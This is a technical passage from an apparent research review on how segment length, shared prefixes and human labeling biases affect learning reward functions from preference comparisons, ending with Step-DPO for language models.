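When two segments differ in score by 6, a hundred labels will probably be unanimous, as in the earlier example of linked clips, and the designer learns little about the size of the gap. Statisticians measure how much an observation helps to estimate a quantity by its Fisher information. For the gap between two segments, a single comparison has an information of P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better segment. The standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information in all the labels. Information is highest when the choice is even and falls quickly as the gap grows, an effect known as saturation:

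| Gap in scores | Chance of choosing the better segment | P(1 − P) | Labels needed to match one even comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 101 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

Careless answers make saturation worse. If labelers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a comparison with a gap of 6 carries only about a two-thousandth of the information of one with a gap of zero. When a labeler chooses the worse segment in such a comparison, a random answer is a much likelier explanation than a small gap.

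Longer segments can still carry more information about a reward, because the same event may happen several times. If an event happens c more times in one segment than in the other, the comparison's information about its value is c² × P(1 − P). For example, in the treasure task, one clip could show n steps in the treasure zone with the key and the other n steps in an empty corner. The information about the value of a treasure step is 0.20 for n = 1, rises to 0.42 for n = 2, then falls to 0.17 for n = 5 and 0.005 for n = 10. Per step watched, the two-step clips carry about 460 times as much information as the ten-step clips.

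Most pairs are less lopsided than this. Suppose the reward varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between two random segments then has a standard deviation of 1.6 for 5-step segments, 3.5 for 25 steps and 7.1 for 100 steps. On average, these comparisons provide about 70%, 40% and 22% as much information as an evenly matched pair. The information loss at 100 steps is much smaller than the table shows for a gap of 7, because some random pairs are close and provide most of the information. A designer can reduce the loss further by choosing pairs with a small gap under the current reward model.

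### How many interactions there are to tell apart

Suppose a task has 10 types of event. A Markov reward then has 10 unknown values, one for each type. If the reward can also depend on any earlier event, there are 10 × 10 ordered pairs of event types, and each pair can occur at any lag from 1 to 99 in a 100-step segment, which makes 9,900 possible interactions. Segments of 25 steps would have only 2,400, because they can't reveal interactions at lags longer than 24 steps.

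Interactions at long lags are also the hardest to observe. If each step is equally likely to contain any of the 10 types, a particular pair of types occurs at lag 1 about once per 100-step segment. The same pair can occur at lag 99 only between the first and last steps, so it appears in about one segment out of 100. In 700 labeled pairs of segments, or 1,400 segments, it would appear about 14 times.

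Testing so many possibilities also produces false alarms. If a designer tested each of the 9,900 interactions with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 495 would look real even if the reward were Markov. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% would require estimates more than 4.6 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2, which takes about five times as many labels.

Supporters of long segments can reply that a designer rarely needs to estimate 9,900 separate numbers. In the treasure task, the key has the same effect at every lag, so a model with that assumption built in has only 100 possible interactions. If exactly one of the 9,900 interactions were real, finding it would take at least 14 yes-or-no answers, since 13 answers can distinguish only 8,192 possibilities. Far more real labels would be needed, but this low minimum shows that the number of possible interactions doesn't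 by itself rule out long segments. The models of Early and colleagues were similarly restricted, since they could carry only two numbers from one step to the next.

### Thumbs-up labels and summed rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how segment length affects learning when each segment gets its own label instead of being compared with another. It divides an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length. With binary feedback, a labeler gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up depends on the segment's total reward just as a choice between two segments depends on the gap between their scores. Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, so a segment's total is at most H·r_max/m.

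They measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses over all its training episodes by not following the best policy from the start. With binary feedback, their bound on the regret contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m).

This factor comes from saturation. If X is a segment's total reward and P is the chance of a thumbs up, then 1/√(P(1 − P)) equals exp(X/2) + exp(−X/2), which is close to exp(X/2) when X is large. Setting X to the largest possible total gives the factor in the bound. In one of their experiments, episodes had 100 steps and r_max was 0.5, so the factor is 3.5 with 20 segments, 12 with 10 segments and about 72 billion with a single segment.

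Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. For some tasks, the regret of any algorithm is at least proportional to

exp((½ − c)·H·r_max/m) × √(S·A·m·K),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of episodes and c any constant between 0 and ½. The result applies only when K is large enough, and the required number itself grows exponentially with H·r_max/m. For a single segment in their experiment, it would exceed 10²¹ episodes. The factor of 72 billion therefore isn't a prediction of the regret, which can't exceed 100 per episode in that task. It means that an agent with one thumbs-up label per episode learns almost nothing in any realistic time. In the experiment, which ran for 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as Du and colleagues increased the number of segments.

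When each label instead gives the segment's total reward plus random noise, the best achievable regret grows with √(H·K) and hardly depends on the number of segments. Shorter segments provide more labels, but each label covers less of the episode, and these effects cancel when estimating the total. In the experiment on summed rewards, regret barely changed with the number of segments. This helps explain why whole episodes worked well for Early and colleagues, whose labels were exact totals, which do not saturate.

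The exponential factor doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. In the tasks that Du and colleagues use for their proof, the best action earns r_max at every step and the others earn slightly less. Nearly every segment gets a thumbs up, so the labels hardly distinguish good actions from bad ones. For example, totals of 10 and 9.5 both produce a thumbs up more than 99.99% of the time. A labeler comparing these two segments would choose the better one 62% of the time, which is close enough to even to be informative. Thumbs-up labels saturate when a segment is very good or very bad. Comparisons saturate when two segments differ greatly, so a designer can avoid saturation by pairing similar segments, whatever their length.

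### Whether to cut segments to equal lengths

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list. It assumes that each step's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the algorithm learns d weights instead of a value for every state and action. As before, with thumbs-up labels, both the upper and the lower bound on regret contain exp(H·r_max/2m), while with summed rewards, both bounds grow with d√(H·K) and the number of segments has little effect.

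Their lower bound for thumbs-up labels also contains a factor of √m, which increases as the segments get shorter. The product of the two factors is smallest when m equals H·r_max, which makes a segment's largest possible total 1. Segments much shorter than this produce labels close to coin flips. The bound applies only when r_max is at least 0.5, so it is only a rough guide. It does agree with the treasure example, where clips of one or two steps gave the most information per step watched.

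In their experiment with thumbs-up labels, r_max was only 0.1 and episodes had 24 steps, so a whole episode's reward could total at most 2.4. Regret still fell substantially as they cut the episode into more segments. Part of the reason may be that their algorithm adds random noise to its reward estimates to encourage exploration. The noise increases with the worst saturation possible at a given segment length, so longer segments make the agent explore more than it needs to.

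Liu and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm could do better by choosing where to cut each trajectory after seeing it. In their bound, a segment of length ℓ adds a cost of

exp(ℓ·r_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓ·r_max).

This term grows faster and faster with segment length, so for a given number of segments the total is lowest when they are all equally long. Suppose r_max is 0.5 and an episode of 24 steps has four segments. The terms add up to 89 if each segment has 6 steps, but to about 1,830 if three have 3 steps and the fourth has 15, with almost all of that total coming from the long segment. The regret bound depends on the square root of this sum, so the uneven split makes that part of the bound about 4.5 times as large. In experiments with four and six segments, equal lengths gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more unequal. Liu and colleagues point out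 that this conclusion depends on the standard method of analysis, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments.

Both papers assume Markov rewards, which matters most when choosing where to cut. Under this assumption, the totals of two neighboring segments add up to the total of the two together, so a cut loses no reward. In the treasure task, however, a cut between the key and the treasure loses the interaction between them. A 15-step segment that contains both events could be more useful than several shorter ones, even though it makes the bound much worse.

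### The number of segments against their length

Assmus and colleagues derived a bound that balances two errors. Suppose a judge can watch N steps in total, divided into segments of L steps, and use them to estimate how much reward a policy earns. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimate is at most

[1/(1 − γ)] × √(L·log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν,

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, and ν is the largest mistake the judge can make about what will happen after the segment ends. The square-root term increases with length because longer segments leave fewer of them to average over. The last term decreases with length because the judge's guess concerns rewards further in the future, which count for less.

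The best segment length depends on the budget, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let γ be 0.9, ν be 2 and δ be 0.05. With 2,500 steps to watch, the bound is lowest for segments of 15 steps. With 10,000 steps the best length is 23, and with 40,000 it is 31. A larger budget reduces only the averaging error, so the judge's guess matters relatively more and the best length increases. The increase is slow, since a budget 16 times as large only about doubles the best length.

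The bound agrees with Assmus and colleagues' test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the best segment length rose with the budget. Episodes had 1,000 steps, and the six budgets ranged from a sixteenth of the main experiment's budget to twice that budget. They averaged results over 4,000 training runs for each combination of length and budget.

These budgets are far beyond what people could label. In the main experiment, the judge saw 90,000 steps at each update, the equivalent of 45 pairs of whole trajectories. Even the smallest budget, 5,625 steps per update, comes to about 560,000 steps over 100 updates, twice as many as people watched for each Atari game in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. With 5-step segments, the same 90,000 steps gave 9,000 pairs per update instead of 45, so the judge, a program, answered 200 times as many questions. A person would need time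 to answer each one, which would make the shortest segments much less attractive.

This bound leaves out saturation because it treats each segment's value as known apart from the judge's guess about the future. Assmus and colleagues also kept saturation from increasing with episode length in their experiments. When the judge compared whole trajectories, they divided the difference in total reward by a number proportional to episode length, so a given difference in average reward per step led to the same choice probability in short and long episodes. Whole-trajectory methods still often did worse as episodes grew, so the decline must have had other causes, such as the smaller number of comparisons or the difficulty of credit assignment.

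A reward with memory would add a third error, due to events before the segment began. Assmus and colleagues have no term for it because their reward is Markov. Unlike the error from their guess about the future, this error would not shrink gradually as segments get longer. If the reward depends on an interaction between events 30 steps apart, segments of 30 steps or fewer contain none of these interactions. If the segments lie end to end, 40-step segments contain a quarter of them and 100-step segments contain 70%. The best length could jump from around 20 steps to well over 30 when the interaction is important enough.

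### Fixed labels or fixed viewing

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* varies segment length while keeping the number of labels the same. It uses 30 small generated delivery tasks, in which a vehicle crosses a grid with good cells, bad cells and a destination. For each task, it creates between 3 and 3,000 labeled pairs, using segments of 1 to 20 random actions, then counts the tasks in which the learned reward leads to near-optimal behavior.

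They did this with two models of how people choose. In the standard model, people compare total rewards. In the other, people compare how far each segment's actions fall short of the best possible ones. In each case, the researchers used the same model to generate the labels and to learn from them. They then calculated the rank correlation between segment length and performance at each number of labels. The correlation is 1 if performance always rises with length and averages 0 if length makes no difference. For the standard model, the average correlation was 0.80 with error-free labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. For the other model, it was 0.25 with error-free labels, which chance could explain, and 0.47 with noisy ones, although there longer segments improved performance only slightly.

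They suggest that longer segments make credit assignment harder but provide information about more combinations of events. In this test the second effect was usually larger, but the budget favored long segments. A label for a pair of 20-step segments covers 20 times as many steps as a label for a pair of single steps. Other studies kept the number of steps fixed instead, and their results tend to go the other way:

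| Study | Lengths (steps) | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* | 1 to 20 | Number of labels | Longer usually better, sometimes by little |
| Adikari and colleagues | 1, 35, 50 | Number of labels | Longer better |
| Assmus and colleagues | 5 to 40 | Steps watched | Best length rises with budget |
| *PAWS* | 1 to 64 | Steps watched, approximately | Shorter better when learning from single steps, little change when learning from whole segments |
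| Du and colleagues, thumbs-up labels | 1 to 100 | Episodes watched | Shorter better |

Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how each study measures labeling effort. In the experiment of Adikari and colleagues, 300 labels covered 30,000 steps when the segments had 50 steps, but only 600 when they had one. Christiano and colleagues had found the same contrast within a single study, where longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Human labeling time grows with segment length, but less than proportionally, because each answer takes some time regardless of length. The rewards were Markov in all five studies, so none of them measures the advantage that long segments are supposed to have when rewards depend on history.

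### What 10,000 steps of viewing can buy

A hypothetical example shows how these drawbacks combine when the reward depends on history. Each trajectory has 100 steps. In the first 80, the agent may visit the key zone, around step 10. In the last 20, it either spends two steps in the treasure zone or stays out of it. Each treasure step is worth 1 logit if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise, so the two events are worth 2 logits together and nothing alone. Labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, remember everything they watch and judge only what they see. The designer can show them 10,000 steps in total, and answering takes no extra time.

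With 20-step segments, each comparison takes 40 steps, so the budget allows 250 comparisons. No segment contains both the key and the treasure, so none of these labels provides information about the interaction.

With random pairs of whole trajectories, each comparison takes 200 steps, which leaves 50 comparisons. Suppose half of the trajectories visit the key zone and, independently, half reach the treasure. The agent also collects coins in the first 80 steps, and the difference in coin value between two trajectories is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. The rewards in the earlier example, which varied by 0.5 per step, would produce a similar spread over 80 steps. For simplicity, suppose the designer already knows what the coins are worth and has to estimate only the value of the key alone, the value of the treasure alone and their interaction.

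In the crossed design, labelers compare two continuations that differ only in the treasure. The designer splits the comparisons as evenly as possible between a prefix with the key and a prefix without it. If labelers watch two complete trajectories, they see the prefix twice and each comparison again takes 200 steps. If they watch the prefix once and then both continuations, each comparison takes 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 steps, which allows 83 comparisons.

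The table gives the standard error of the estimated interaction, whose true value is 2, and the chance that the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. It also includes pairs of whole trajectories that a designer has matched to have the same coin value:

| Design | Comparisons | Standard error | Chance of detecting the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step segments | 250 | No estimate | None |
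| Random whole trajectories | 50 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Whole trajectories with equal coin values | 50 | 1.0 | 51% |
| Crossed design, prefix watched twice | 50 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Crossed design, prefix watched once | 83 | 0.57 | 94% |

For the last row, the 42 labels after the prefix with the key each have an information of 0.105, and the 41 labels after the other prefix each have 0.25. The variance is 1/(42 × 0.105) + 1/(41 × 0.25) = 0.32, and its square root is 0.57. These approximations are less reliable for small samples. For example, when labelers watch the prefix twice, there is a 4% chance that all 25 choose the treasure after the prefix with the key, in which case the estimated logit is infinite.

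Matching the coins reduces the standard error from 1.6 to 1.0 without any shared prefix, so much of the crossed design's benefit comes from removing unrelated differences. The result for random pairs also depends heavily on how much the gaps vary. If the coin values differed by exactly 6 in every pair, no pair would be close and the standard error would rise to 5.7. Showing the prefix once is worthwhile only if labelers remember it while comparing the continuations.

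Short segments would work best if the designer already knew that the key mattered. A symbol on the screen could then show whether the agent has the key, so nobody would have to watch the prefix, and the 250 comparisons of 20-step segments would measure the interaction with a standard error of 0.33.

The crossed design also requires the designer to suspect in advance that the key matters, and it measures only one interaction at a time. Random pairs of whole trajectories provide some information about every interaction that occurs in them, but they would need about 400 comparisons, or 80,000 steps, to match the precision of the crossed design with the prefix watched once. Testing eight suspected interactions one by one with crossed designs would take as many steps. With more than eight, random whole trajectories could take fewer steps, provided that each interaction occurs as often as this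 one and that estimating several at once reduces precision only slightly. Testing all 100 pairs of event types with crossed designs would take a million steps.

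## How people judge segments with a missing, a long or a shared history

In the 10,000-step example, labelers remembered everything they watched and judged only what they saw. Real people don't reliably do either. When they see a short clip, they think about what will happen next. They remember some moments of a long recording much better than others. When two recordings begin the same way, they may leave the beginning out of the comparison. These habits can make a reward look history-dependent when it isn't, or hide a dependence that exists.

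### Judging a clip by what comes next

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* provides the clearest human data. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and other moves usually cost a dollar or two. The workers learned these amounts and drove the van themselves before judging, so they could have totaled each clip. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

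They compared the standard model with one in which people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its moves fall less far short of the best possible ones. When moves have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(s₀) − [Σ r + V(s_T)],

where V(s) is the most reward the van could still earn from state s, s₀ is the first state of the clip and s_T is the last. A labeler who judges by regret therefore has to look beyond the end of the clip.

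On preferences not used for fitting, the regret model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 and the standard model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for coin flips. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the answer people chose, and the standard model 54%. The regret model describes the preferences better, but neither model predicts single answers well. A second test looked only at pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

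Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score, which adds the labeler's own forecast to the rewards in the clip:

score = Σ r + V(s_T).

V is now the reward the labeler expects to follow, whether or not that expectation is correct, and the value of the starting state no longer appears. An invented example shows how the three models differ. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end of a corridor. In clip A, it starts 8 squares from the end and moves 2 squares closer. In clip B, it starts 2 squares from the end and moves 2 squares back. The agent loses 2 points in each clip, so someone who adds up rewards is indifferent. Someone who judges by regret chooses A 98% of the time, because the agent in B finishes four squares behind where the best moves would have put it. Someone who judges by Marklund and Van Roy's score chooses B 88% of the time, because the agent in B finishes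 closer to the end.

With their model, the correct reward can be learned even from labelers who are wrong about the environment. They simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on every corner. An algorithm that estimated r and V together recovered the same reward from both people's choices, and the mistaken belief was reflected in V instead. Marklund and Van Roy also prove that this works in general if people's long-run goals fit a Markov reward and they judge each clip by the future they imagine after it.

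It took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, far more than most studies with people collect. Larger forecasts slowed learning. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the forecasts then cancel. Marklund and Van Roy collected no choices from real people, so the evidence that people forecast comes mainly from the delivery task.

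### How a forecast can look like memory

A labeler's forecast concerns the future, but a reward model with memory can absorb it as if it were an effect of the past. Rearranging Marklund and Van Roy's score shows when this happens:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) = V(s₀) + Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

The extra terms in the brackets cancel from one step to the next and leave V(s_T) − V(s₀), so both sides are equal. Each bracket is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current step and the state it leads to. If both clips start in the same state, V(s₀) cancels in the comparison, and a labeler who forecasts makes the same choices as one who adds up the bracketed rewards. The bracketed rewards differ from r only by potential shaping, so the same behavior is optimal under both, even if the forecasts are wrong, as long as labelers expect no further reward after an episode ends.

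If the clips start in different states, V(s₀) stays in the comparison as a bonus for the first step alone. A Markov reward can't represent this bonus because it gives a state the same reward wherever it appears in a clip. A model with memory can represent it because its memory is empty only at the first step, so it will fit the choices better even though the labeler's goals don't depend on history.

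The results of Kim and colleagues don't show whether memory or unequal weights gave *Preference Transformer* its advantage. People's forecasts are a third possible explanation, and they could also explain why the advantage in hopping and walking almost vanished when a program supplied the labels.

Comparisons that share a prefix remove much of the problem. When two runs start from the same state and continue to the end of the episode, labelers have nothing left to forecast, and regret and summed reward predict the same choices if moves have predictable results. Stopping the continuations early brings the problem back. In the treasure task, suppose one continuation ends in the treasure zone after two steps and labelers expect the agent to stay for three more. After the prefix with the key, they will value the continuation at 5 instead of 2, and the crossed design will overestimate the interaction.

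People's guesses about what happened before a clip are harder to remove than their forecasts of what happens after it. A forecast can be estimated separately because it applies to the clip's last state, but a guess about the past, such as whether the agent has the key, can change the value of every step and so affect the fitted reward in the ways already described.

### What people remember of a long recording

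Labelers who see a whole trajectory don't have to guess any of it, but they have to remember it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, studied how people sum up an experience after it ends. In their first experiment, 32 people watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, rated their feelings continuously, and gave each clip an overall rating at the end. Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, describe the clips as short and plotless, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each clip had two versions, one three times as long as the other.

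The length of a film had little effect on its overall rating, a finding psychologists call duration neglect. A weighted average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the rating well, which they call the peak-end rule, and adding duration did not improve the prediction. In the second experiment, 96 people ranked the same clips by how much each had contributed to their overall pleasure or discomfort. One group knew about the ranking in advance and could judge while watching, and the other had to rank from memory. Duration had small effects on the rankings, and these were even smaller in the group that relied on memory.

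Kahneman and colleagues also found that people act on these memories. Their subjects held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

Later work largely supports the peak-end rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect that held up across conditions and was stronger than the effect of duration. However, the average of all the moments predicted people's evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Fredrickson's review, *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, described the evidence as robust but qualified.

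If labelers average over a recording, segments of equal length cause no problem for reward learning, because the segment with the higher average also has the higher sum. If they follow the peak-end rule, which averages the best step and the final step, they can prefer the segment with the lower sum. Suppose one agent has the key, spends 20 steps in the treasure zone halfway through the episode and then leaves, while another reaches the treasure only for the last two steps. Their true totals are 20 and 2, but the peak-end rule gives the first agent 0.5 and the second 1, so labelers would prefer the second.

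A reward model with memory could fit such choices by learning that only the first step of treasure counts, or that treasure is worth more late in an episode. Either history-dependent reward would predict new labels well, but an agent trained on the first would touch the treasure once and leave, and an agent trained on the second would wait until the end to go there. In each case the model would have learned how labelers remember recordings instead of what they value, which is what the designer wanted.

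The same thing can happen with the key. If half the labelers have forgotten it by the time the treasure appears and see no reason to prefer either continuation, the interaction appears to shrink from 2 to 0.8. If more labelers forget at longer lags, the key's effect appears to fade with time.

These findings may not carry over fully to labelers. The subjects were rating their own feelings, while a labeler judges how well someone else did a job. A labeler who compares two recordings side by side can also see that one agent stayed longer at the treasure, and researchers on both sides of the debate over duration neglect accept that duration counts for more when something draws attention to it. Some effects of order may also be real preferences. In a 2000 paper on when duration matters, Ariely and Loewenstein list studies in which people preferred sequences that improve over time, including payments,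 vacations and queues. Someone choosing between payment schedules in advance has nothing to remember, so a preference for rising payments can't come from a faulty memory.

A designer could try to separate labelers' memory from their goals for the agent by copying the two groups in the film experiment, with some labelers scoring a recording as they watch and others judging it afterwards. The designer could also play the same recording at different speeds. Playback speed shouldn't change what people want from the agent, but forgetting probably depends on how many seconds have passed. If the estimated interaction fades with viewing time instead of with the number of steps, it probably reflects the labeler's memory.

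### Overlooking a shared beginning

People may also ignore a prefix that they remember perfectly. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people's tendency to simplify a choice by discarding what the options have in common, and called it the isolation effect.

One of Kahneman and Tversky's problems closely resembles a shared-prefix comparison. Players have a 75% chance of leaving a game with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game begins, they must choose whether the second stage will give them 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. Of 141 people, 78% chose the certain 3,000. Over both stages, the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Of 95 people who were given the choice in that form, 65% chose the 4,000. People in the first group had apparently ignored the first stage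 because it was the same for both options.

In another problem, one group imagined receiving a bonus of 1,000 pounds and then chose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. A second group imagined receiving a bonus of 2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. The possible final amounts were the same for both groups, but 84% of the first group took the certain option and 69% of the second took the gamble. Both groups had judged the gains and losses without adding the bonus.

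People read about these imaginary gambles instead of watching recordings, so the size of the effect in a crossed design is unknown. Its direction is clear, since labelers who ignore the prefix move the difference between the logits toward zero. Ignoring it is often sensible because u(p) cancels anyway, but in the treasure task it also means ignoring that the agent has the key.

### Recordings that look alike

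Labelers in a crossed design also have to notice a small difference between two otherwise identical recordings. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested this ability on themselves in their paper on *S-EPOA*, a method for choosing which clips to compare. They labeled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots for each size of gap in true reward. The smaller the gap, the less often their labels agreed with the true reward.

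Under the Bradley–Terry model, such errors are useful because their frequency indicates the size of the gap. Mu and colleagues worry that people can't see small differences at all, which would be worse. They simulate this with a program that answers at random whenever the two full episodes behind the clips differ in reward by less than a set fraction of the recent average. Comparisons below that threshold carry no information, although under the Bradley–Terry model they would be the most informative.

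Many methods make this more likely by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which the models disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that these tend to be pairs with similar totals. With the threshold at 30%, their program could tell the two segments apart in 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen this way, depending on the task, and in 29% to 48% of pairs chosen from clearly different behaviors. People also found the pairs from clearly different behaviors easier to judge.

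In the treasure task, a two-step visit to the treasure works best statistically, but few labelers would notice it at the speed of the clips that Mu and colleagues labeled. Those clips showed 50 steps in 1.5 seconds, so the visit would last 0.06 seconds. The designer would have to slow the recording down after the branch point, because a longer visit would be easier to see but would saturate the comparison.

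The table shows how these habits would change the earlier crossed design, where x is a two-step visit to the treasure zone and y is two steps in an empty corner. In the last column, y includes a coin.

| How labelers behave | Choose x after the key | Choose x without the key | Difference in logits | Preference reverses with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and use everything | 88% | 50% | 2.0 | Yes |
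| Answer at random 30% of the time | 77% | 50% | 1.2 | Yes, but more weakly |
| Half ignore the prefix and assume the agent has the key | 88% | 69% | 1.2 | No |
| Half ignore the prefix and assume it doesn't | 69% | 50% | 0.8 | No |
| Expect three more steps of treasure after x | 99% | 50% | 5.0 | Yes, more strongly |

Random answers and labelers who ignore the prefix can shrink the estimate by the same amount, so the difference between the logits doesn't show which is responsible. The coin helps distinguish them, because random answers weaken a reversal without removing it, while a reversal disappears once half the labelers ignore the prefix.

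### Showing or hiding the prefix

Hiding the prefix makes the comparisons after p and q look identical, so the difference between the logits should be zero whatever the true reward. Labelers' choices in this condition are a useful baseline because they show what people assume when they don't know the history. If people choose the treasure 69% of the time when the prefix is hidden, 88% after seeing the agent get the key and 50% after seeing the agent miss it, they are using the prefix. If all three figures are the same, they may be ignoring the prefix, or it may not matter to them. Asking afterwards whether the agent had the key would at least identify the labelers who hadn't noticed.

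When the prefix is visible, the designer can play it once before both continuations or play each trajectory in full. Playing it once saves viewing time, and in the earlier example it raised the chance of detecting the interaction from 78% to 94%. But it also presents the prefix as shared, and people discard a prefix when they see it that way. If half the labelers then ignored the prefix and assumed that the agent had the key, the chance of detection would fall to about 54%, and playing each trajectory in full would be better.

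Having the same people judge after both prefixes prevents a false reversal caused by mixing different labelers, but it can also bias their answers. People pay more attention to a feature when they see it vary, so someone who sees the same continuations twice, once with the key and once without, may conclude that the key is supposed to matter and answer accordingly. Placing the two comparisons far apart, with unrelated ones in between, should reduce this bias.

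### Changing how people judge

A designer can try to change people's habits instead of building a model around them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with the delivery task. Labelers saw two short paths, mostly three moves long, and in the basic version answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" To move them toward judging by summed reward or by regret, the researchers displayed that measure for each path, taught labelers to calculate it, or changed only the question. For example, one group had to say which path had "better immediate outcomes," and another which path reflected "better decision-making."

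| Intervention | People per group | Choices moved toward summed reward | Choices moved toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The researchers think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already judged more by regret than by summed reward. Even after training in summed reward, people's judgments in the new task fitted the summed-reward model less closely than untrained people's judgments fitted the regret model.

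Choices that conformed to a model didn't always lead to a better learned reward. People trained to add up rewards on the delivery task did so, but the rewards learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify. In another version, tunnels moved the van to random places. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved their choices significantly toward regret.

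The labelers who remained in the study were also unusually careful. The researchers excluded 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the question experiment because they failed a test of understanding or made a choice that showed they weren't paying attention. If about half of recruits fail on clips of three moves, a designer who relies on people following an 80-step prefix should expect to lose many too.

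Because the reward in this study was Markov, the study offers no direct evidence on whether instructions can make people take history into account. Christiano and colleagues told people to judge only what the clip shows, which encourages them to ignore history. A designer of crossed comparisons could ask, "Given everything the agent has done so far, which ending is better?" This would probably counteract the isolation effect, but it also suggests that the history ought to matter, and labelers might respond by finding a connection that they don't care about. Asking the same question about a task in which the history is known to be irrelevant would show how much of the measured interaction comes from the wording.

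## What has been tried with branched trajectories

Comparisons that share a prefix are already common in the training of language models. A language model answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the prompt is the prefix, the answers are the continuations, and the branch point is the first token of the answer. If the answers are replies in a longer conversation, the prefix also includes every earlier turn.

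Researchers have since moved the branch point into the answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from comparing full solutions to judging single steps. Most of this work aims at credit assignment. If two solutions share a beginning and only one succeeds, the difference must have arisen after the branch point. Testing whether a continuation's value depends on its prefix is a separate aim that requires a crossed design, which few researchers use.

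### Branching at the first mistake

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula and gives answer y to prompt x the score

β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The scores then differ by 0.69, and the predicted chance of choosing the preferred answer is 67%.

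The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so training against an answer discourages every step. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) points out that most wrong solutions to math problems start correctly and go wrong partway. Rejecting the whole solution also discourages the correct steps before the mistake.

Step-DPO compares only the first wrong step of a solution with a correct alternative. Lai and colleagues had a model solve math problems with known answers and kept the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 found the first wrong step in each. The model then wrote several new continuations from the steps before the mistake, and the researchers used the first step of those that reached the right answer as the preferred step. Because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, a person or GPT-4 could also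 remove bad replacement steps. This produced about 10,000 pairs. The shared steps have the same probability on both sides of a pair, so they cancel, as u(p) did in the algebra of shared prefixes.

A 72-billion-parameter model from 2024 solved 61.7% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set before DPO training. With 5,000 training pairs, ordinary DPO raised its score to 62.5% and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before training, 55.0% after ordinary DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO.

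Whether a math step is correct depends on the steps before it. For example, multiplying by 24 is right only if those steps make 24 the relevant number. Step-DPO's judge takes the earlier steps into account when looking for the first mistake. But Step-DPO doesn't compare the same two steps after a different prefix, so its pairs can't separate a step's own value from its interaction with the prefix.

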